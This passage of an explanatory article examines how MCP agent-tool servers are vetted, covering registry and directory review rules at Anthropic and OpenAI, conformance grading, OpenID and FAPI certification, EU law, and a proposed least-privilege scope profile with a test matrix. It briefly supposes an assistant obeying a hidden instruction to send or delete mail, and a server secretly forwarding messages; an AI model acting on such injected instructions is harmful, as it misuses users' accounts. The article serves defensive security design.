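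The community registry's maintainers leave security scanning to the sites that host the software and the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. The moderation policy lists GitHub's registry as one place where closer moderation should happen. But when GitHub launched its registry, it planned to include servers from the community registry automatically. Unless GitHub adds a check before listing them, a server could appear in both registries without anyone testing it.

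Sterling Dreyer of Arcade wants the official registries to run the conformance suite on each server before listing it, reject servers that fail a MUST requirement, and display a grade from A to F. Dreyer also proposes an official badge for frameworks that produce compliant servers by default. The badge looks easier to introduce, since the project already rates its own SDKs. Grading servers would need a change of policy, because the registry group's charter excludes ranking servers for users, according to Model Context Protocol. Grading would also need better tests, because a server could have earned an A from the mid-2026 suite for well-formed messages even if it gave strangers access to its mailboxes.

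### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

The directories of the large AI companies have stricter rules. When a developer submits a server to Anthropic's directory, software scans it for policy violations and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Anthropic may later choose servers that seem especially useful, and its reviewers test each tool before giving the server a "Verified" label. Anthropic tells users that this label "isn't a security audit" and that a developer can change the tools after the review.

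A directory can require what a protocol leaves optional, without waiting for a change to the specification. MCP only recommends its authorization rules, and its hints about a tool's behaviour are optional. Anthropic's directory policy requires OAuth for any remote server that needs a login, and it requires hints that mark tools as read-only or destructive (Anthropic). According to an Anthropic help page, missing hints were the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 30% of cases.

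Under its review criteria, Anthropic rejects any tool that both reads and changes data, and the developer has to split it. This condition would also prevent a trick described earlier, in which a developer makes a mail server's permissions look narrow by merging all 12 operations into a single `mail` tool. The split matters because Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time, while destructive tools always trigger a prompt. But the criteria don't cover scopes, so a developer could offer 12 separate tools that all need the same "full" scope, and users would still have to grant everything to archive one email.

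OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* come closer to a rule on least privilege by limiting permission requests to "what is necessary for the plugin to function". A plugin is a package that can include an MCP server. The guidelines would exclude a weather plugin that asks for access to email, but probably not the mail server, because a plugin with 12 mail operations needs all 12 permissions to function. Least privilege would instead limit the permissions to those needed for the user's current task.

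OpenAI also has a procedure for tools that change after approval, which its *Remote MCP server review requirements* describe with a note-taking example. The developer adds a tool called `create_note`, gives the `search` tool a new input and deletes `archive_note`. OpenAI periodically fetches the server's list of tools and compares it with the published one. It removes the deleted tool at once and makes the new one available only after automated checks. If the new version of `search` doesn't pass, users keep the old definition.

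This is the pinning procedure described earlier, except that OpenAI does the comparing and users don't have to approve every harmless rewording. It also covers moves to another host, like those Kraishan found in the official registry, because a server with a new host name needs a new submission. But OpenAI stores only each tool's definition, not the code behind it, so a faulty rewrite of the mail server's token check, as in the earlier example, would go live without a review.

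| | Official MCP registry | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of who the publisher is | Control of a GitHub account or domain | No technical proof of domain ownership | Verified identity of the person or business |
| Check before listing | No security scan of the code | Automatic scan, plus a test of each tool for the Verified label | Automated scans or manual review |
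| Rule on permissions | None | Separate tools for reading and writing | Only what the plugin needs to function |
| When a tool changes | No check of the tool | Ongoing reviews, but changes can come first | Old definition stays until the new one passes |
| Can users connect an unlisted server? | Yes | Yes, as a custom connector | Yes, for private use |

Both companies also exclude whole categories of tools from their directories, such as tools that transfer money. A ban like this is crude, but reviewers can apply it without testing anything, and it keeps out some of the tools that could do the most harm.

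### Refusing a listing and refusing a connection

Removal from a directory makes a developer's tool harder to find. According to Anthropic, Claude may suggest listed connectors during a conversation, and a connector that is no longer listed loses that exposure. In ChatGPT, even a published plugin appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it. Otherwise users have to search for it or follow a link. The developer of a removed server can still send customers the server's address.

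Dreyer therefore wants hosts to refuse the connection itself, as browsers do with some websites. In the April 2026 talk, Dreyer said non-compliance had "zero consequences". This was nearly true of servers that users connect by address, but SDK maintainers could already lose a tier.

Refusing tools with a broken input schema is the easiest of Dreyer's suggestions to carry out, because the host already receives the schema. But it would have blocked about one in five of the tools in Arcade's survey, many of them for harmless faults. Refusing servers that skip the token check would affect security more directly. The host would need to know which tools are supposed to be public, though, and it would face the problem of too many warnings, which browser makers avoided by waiting.

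Large hosts would have the leverage to refuse servers. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*. But a host that refuses popular servers before its competitors do may lose users to them.

Employers don't have this problem, because their staff can't easily choose another host. On Claude's business plans, an owner of the account decides which connectors the organization adds, and on some plans staff can only request them. Administrators of ChatGPT workspaces have similar control, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*. At Dartmouth, a US university, staff review the security of each connector before anyone may use it, and again if its scope changes. A company that sends all its agents' calls through a gateway can also block a single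 tool, or every server that isn't on its own list.

These refusals take effect immediately, but each protects only one organization. If 500 companies review the same mail server, they repeat the same work 500 times, and individual users don't benefit. A shared test result could save much of that effort, and employers would be a natural group to demand one.

The server's side can refuse too. An MCP client can identify itself with the web address of a document that describes it. The authorization server reads the document and decides whether to issue a token, as the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* explains. The storage company from the first example could use this to turn away every host it hasn't approved. That would protect its users' files from careless hosts, but the company could also shut out a small developer's host for commercial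 reasons.

### What governments can require

Most of what US agencies have published on agent tools is advice. In May, the NSA (2026) released recommendations for organizations that adopt MCP. The agency also doubts that approving individual products is enough. It says nobody can patch the risks at a single interface or endpoint, since small inconsistencies between parts can add up to an exploitable fault. NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026, but NIST doesn't regulate companies, and its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

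Buyers can quite easily use a contract to grant, refuse or withdraw approval of tools. A government department that buys an AI assistant could require every connected server to pass a named test, and require the supplier to disconnect any server that later fails. Cloud services that sell to US federal agencies already go through a security authorization programme called FedRAMP. A public buyer can't ban a server for everyone else, but a supplier that changes its product for a large customer may well sell the same version to others.

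The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a binding law that covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main security duties apply from 11 December 2027. Those duties include secure default settings and protection against unauthorized access. Authorities can order a product off the market, and the most serious violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

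Whether the Act covers an MCP server depends on how the developer supplies it. The Act would probably cover a company that sells a local server or an AI application with built-in connectors. A remote server is covered if it is part of such a product, the product can't work without it, and the manufacturer is responsible for it. A server offered only as an online service may fall outside the Act. Most free software that nobody supplies commercially is also outside it. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties.

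The Act also doesn't define a scope or say how narrow one should be. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, and they will want a technical standard to cite when an authority asks what "unauthorized access" means for an agent's tools. A least-privilege test could therefore have a legal use, but it still has to be written.

| Instrument | Who has to comply |
| --- | --- |
| NSA guidance on MCP | Nobody |
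| NIST standards | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts them |
| Directory rules | Developers who want a listing |
| A public buyer's contract | The supplier |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers that sell covered products in the EU |

### An exam for people and a test between partners

In September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation launched what it called the first official certification for MCP, the Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA). It certifies people, who take a two-hour multiple-choice exam in which security and governance make up 24% of the marks. The topics include consent, permissions and trust boundaries, and there are no prerequisites, according to the Linux Foundation's *Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA)*.

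Training developers is worthwhile, but knowing the rules doesn't guarantee a compliant server, as *mcpgantlet*'s developer found. Buyers may also confuse certificates for developers with certificates for servers. A company can truthfully advertise "MCP-certified engineers" even if nobody has tested its server.

The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains login standards built on OAuth, has organized something closer to a product test. Its community group on AI identity invited makers of MCP clients, servers, gateways and login systems to test their products with one another. The results are due at a conference on 7–9 December 2026. Under the plan that the OpenID Foundation published, the event works like this:

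1. Each participant chooses a role, such as client or server, and finds a partner with a matching role.
2. The partners connect their products and try out a list of features.
3. Each fills in a table about the other's product. A tick means that the product supports the feature and enforces it.
4. The organizers accept the tables if they don't contradict each other, and later make them public.
5. A participant with at least one tick in its summary table has completed the event successfully.

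The threshold for the OAuth summary tick is low. An MCP server gets the tick if a partner confirms that the server publishes metadata telling clients where to log in. This check is useful because most servers in Arcade's survey didn't publish that metadata. But the tick doesn't require a second feature, which lets the server name the scope it needs. The tables also don't cover whether a server refuses an access token issued for another server.

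A product gets a tick in the final table if any one partner gives it one, so a product that works with one client and fails with nine could show the same tick as a product that works with all ten. The organizers plan to publish the number of partners beside each result, which helps. Participants also choose their own partners and fill in each other's tables, so they may not look very hard for faults. These rules are reasonable for an event meant to find out what works between companies, but they would be poor rules for a security certificate.

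A2A also has a test suite, the A2A Technology Compatibility Kit, which checks whether an agent follows the protocol's specification. Agents can use A2A without passing it, and no test against the specification could have caught the missing delegation rule that Zheng and Zhang found.

### OpenID certification

The OpenID Foundation has run a separate certification programme for login software since 2015, and this is probably the closest existing model for agent tools. The maker of a login server goes through these steps:

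1. It chooses a profile, which is a fixed selection of rules and options for a particular use.
2. It runs the foundation's automated test suite against the working product. The suite is open source, so this costs nothing.
3. It fixes any failures, then submits the test logs with a signed declaration that the product conforms.
4. It pays a fee, and the foundation adds the product and its profile to a public list.

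This is mostly a supplier's declaration of conformity. It is more credible than usual because customers and competitors can run the same tests, so a maker that submits a false result risks public embarrassment.

The strictest profiles belong to a family called FAPI, originally short for Financial-grade API. Ordinary OAuth leaves developers many choices, some of them unsafe, and FAPI removes most of those. For example, a normal access token works for anyone who holds it. FAPI requires the client to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. MCP's maintainers are interested in the same technique, according to McDaniel's account of a talk by the lead maintainer Den Delimarsky.

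In open banking, a customer lets another company's app read a bank account or make payments from it. The schemes in the UK, Australia and Brazil all built their security rules on the FAPI profile, and Brazil made certification a condition of taking part. Many Brazilian banks then certified their systems. This is good evidence that a regulator can get companies to take an otherwise voluntary test, but it doesn't show whether fraud fell. That would require comparing incidents at certified and uncertified banks, or at the same banks before and after certification.

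Daniel Fett, Pedram Hosseyni and Ralf Küsters (2019) also checked the profile itself, in *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API*. They built a mathematical model of an early version, found several attacks that its designers had meant to rule out, and proved that a corrected version met their security goals. A bank could have passed every test of the early version and still been open to those attacks, much like the Bluetooth products that accepted one-byte keys. Researchers can analyse a narrow profile as a whole because it is small, but doing the same for everything in MCP would be far harder.

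FAPI protects how a client obtains and uses a token, but lets each scheme decide how broad the token's permissions are. This works for banks because they offer much the same services, so a scheme can decide once that reading a balance and making a payment need separate permissions. MCP servers do much more varied things, from sending email to editing films. A common list of scopes might still be possible for the most popular kinds of tool, such as mail, files and calendars.

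### Cost, control and misplaced trust

Many MCP developers work alone and give their servers away, so even a modest fee could drive them out. But an automated test of token checks involves little of the laboratory work, staff review and fees that make up most of the cost of certification. Anthropic lists connectors for free and promises never to charge. Retesting would be a larger burden for volunteers, because someone has to fix each failure. A developer who can't fix failures in a server with access to people's mailboxes arguably shouldn't offer it to strangers, although it would be excessive to demand the same for a server that only reports the weather.

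The objection about control is harder to answer. The foundation's Technical Committee, which reviews new projects, has one seat for each of the eight companies in the top membership class (Agentic AI Foundation), including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Outside the foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI set the rules for their own directories and can remove a server for any reason (Anthropic; OpenAI). OpenAI also expects plugins to do something its own products don't. A developer whose tool competes with a ChatGPT feature could therefore lose its listing even if the tool is secure.

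A public test would at least separate the two kinds of refusal. If a server has passed and a directory still removes it on security grounds, the developer can ask which test it failed, though the directory doesn't have to take it back. The foundation could require a written reason for refusing its mark and let someone other than a competitor hear appeals, but it can't impose these rules on a company's own directory.

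A badge can also mislead the people who trust it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that awarded seals for privacy practices. It compared lists of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites to look for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of TRUSTe's sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

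Edelman's explanation is that the seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that visitors had reason to doubt, since a famous retailer doesn't need one. The data can't show that a seal made any site worse, and both the seal and the ratings are now very old. But sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was slower to admit them, did slightly better than average, so the problem seems to be lenient certification rather than certification itself.

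The same could easily happen with agent tools. A proposal for the SDK tiers suggested badges such as "90% MCP Compliant" (Model Context Protocol). The PHP SDK passed 77 of its 117 client and server tests, so its badge would show 66%. Nobody could tell from that number that the client failed nearly every authorization test, and an SDK that failed the same tests but passed more of the others would get a higher percentage.

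A difficult test would keep out careless developers but not dishonest ones. Someone who wants to steal email can write a server that handles every token correctly while secretly forwarding each message, and has a strong reason to seek a badge. The badge should therefore name the tested property, for example "refuses calls beyond the granted scope". It may be better still to show users no badge and let hosts read the test result and adjust their behaviour.

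### An outline of a least-privilege profile

Such a profile for MCP would have to combine parts of several regimes. This outline is an inference from how those regimes work, and neither the foundation nor any company has adopted it. It covers only remote servers that protect private data, because local servers don't use scopes.

The rules come first. A server that claims the profile would have to:

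- refuse any call without a token, with a token for another server, or with too narrow a scope
- publish which scope each operation needs
- name the narrowest sufficient scope when it refuses a call
- keep reading, ordinary changes, outgoing messages and deletion in separate scopes

Clients that claim conformance could request only the scope named in the refusal, and would have to give up added permissions after a fixed time. All of these requirements would be MUSTs. Several are only recommendations in MCP today, and some are not in MCP at all.

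The invented mail server would need four scopes: "read" with four operations, "organise" with three (archiving, labelling and adding a filter), "send" with three and "delete" with two. A program could generate the test from the published list. It would call all 12 operations with no token, with a token for each scope, and with a token for another server:

| Token | Calls | Server must refuse | Server must allow |
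| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Read | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Organise | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Send | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Delete | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| For another server | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 60 | 12 |

To archive the landlord's email, the assistant would now need "read" and "organise". Those scopes grant seven permissions, five of them unneeded, compared with ten under the original "full" scope. The assistant could no longer send or delete anything, even if it encountered a hidden instruction to do so.

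An assessor would have to check whether the developer put each operation in the right scope, because a program can't judge that. For example, a filter that forwards all future mail to a stranger belongs under "send", even though a filter may look like ordinary tidying. Anthropic's reviewers already make a similar judgment when they compare a tool's read-only hint with what the tool does.

The developer would then sign a declaration that names the server's address, version and scopes, and the test suite version. The foundation could publish it with the test logs and let it expire after 90 days. The server would undergo a new test whenever its tools or scopes changed, and also on a random date in between to catch changes to the code alone. Anyone could report a call that the server wrongly accepts. If the foundation could reproduce the fault, it would give the developer a short time to fix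 it, then add the server to a list of withdrawn declarations that hosts download every day.

The sanction could start small. Whether Claude asks before running a tool currently depends partly on a hint the server supplies about itself. A host could instead skip some prompts only for servers with a valid declaration and ask before every call to the rest. Because users dislike prompts, developers would then have a commercial reason to pass the conformance tests. Directories could later require the declaration for servers that handle mail, files and other sensitive data, and once most of these servers comply, hosts could refuse to connect to those that don't.

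The official suite would first need support for testing servers that require a login, but a directory needn't wait for the foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI already ask developers of such servers for a test account with sample data, so either could run the 72 calls during its existing review.
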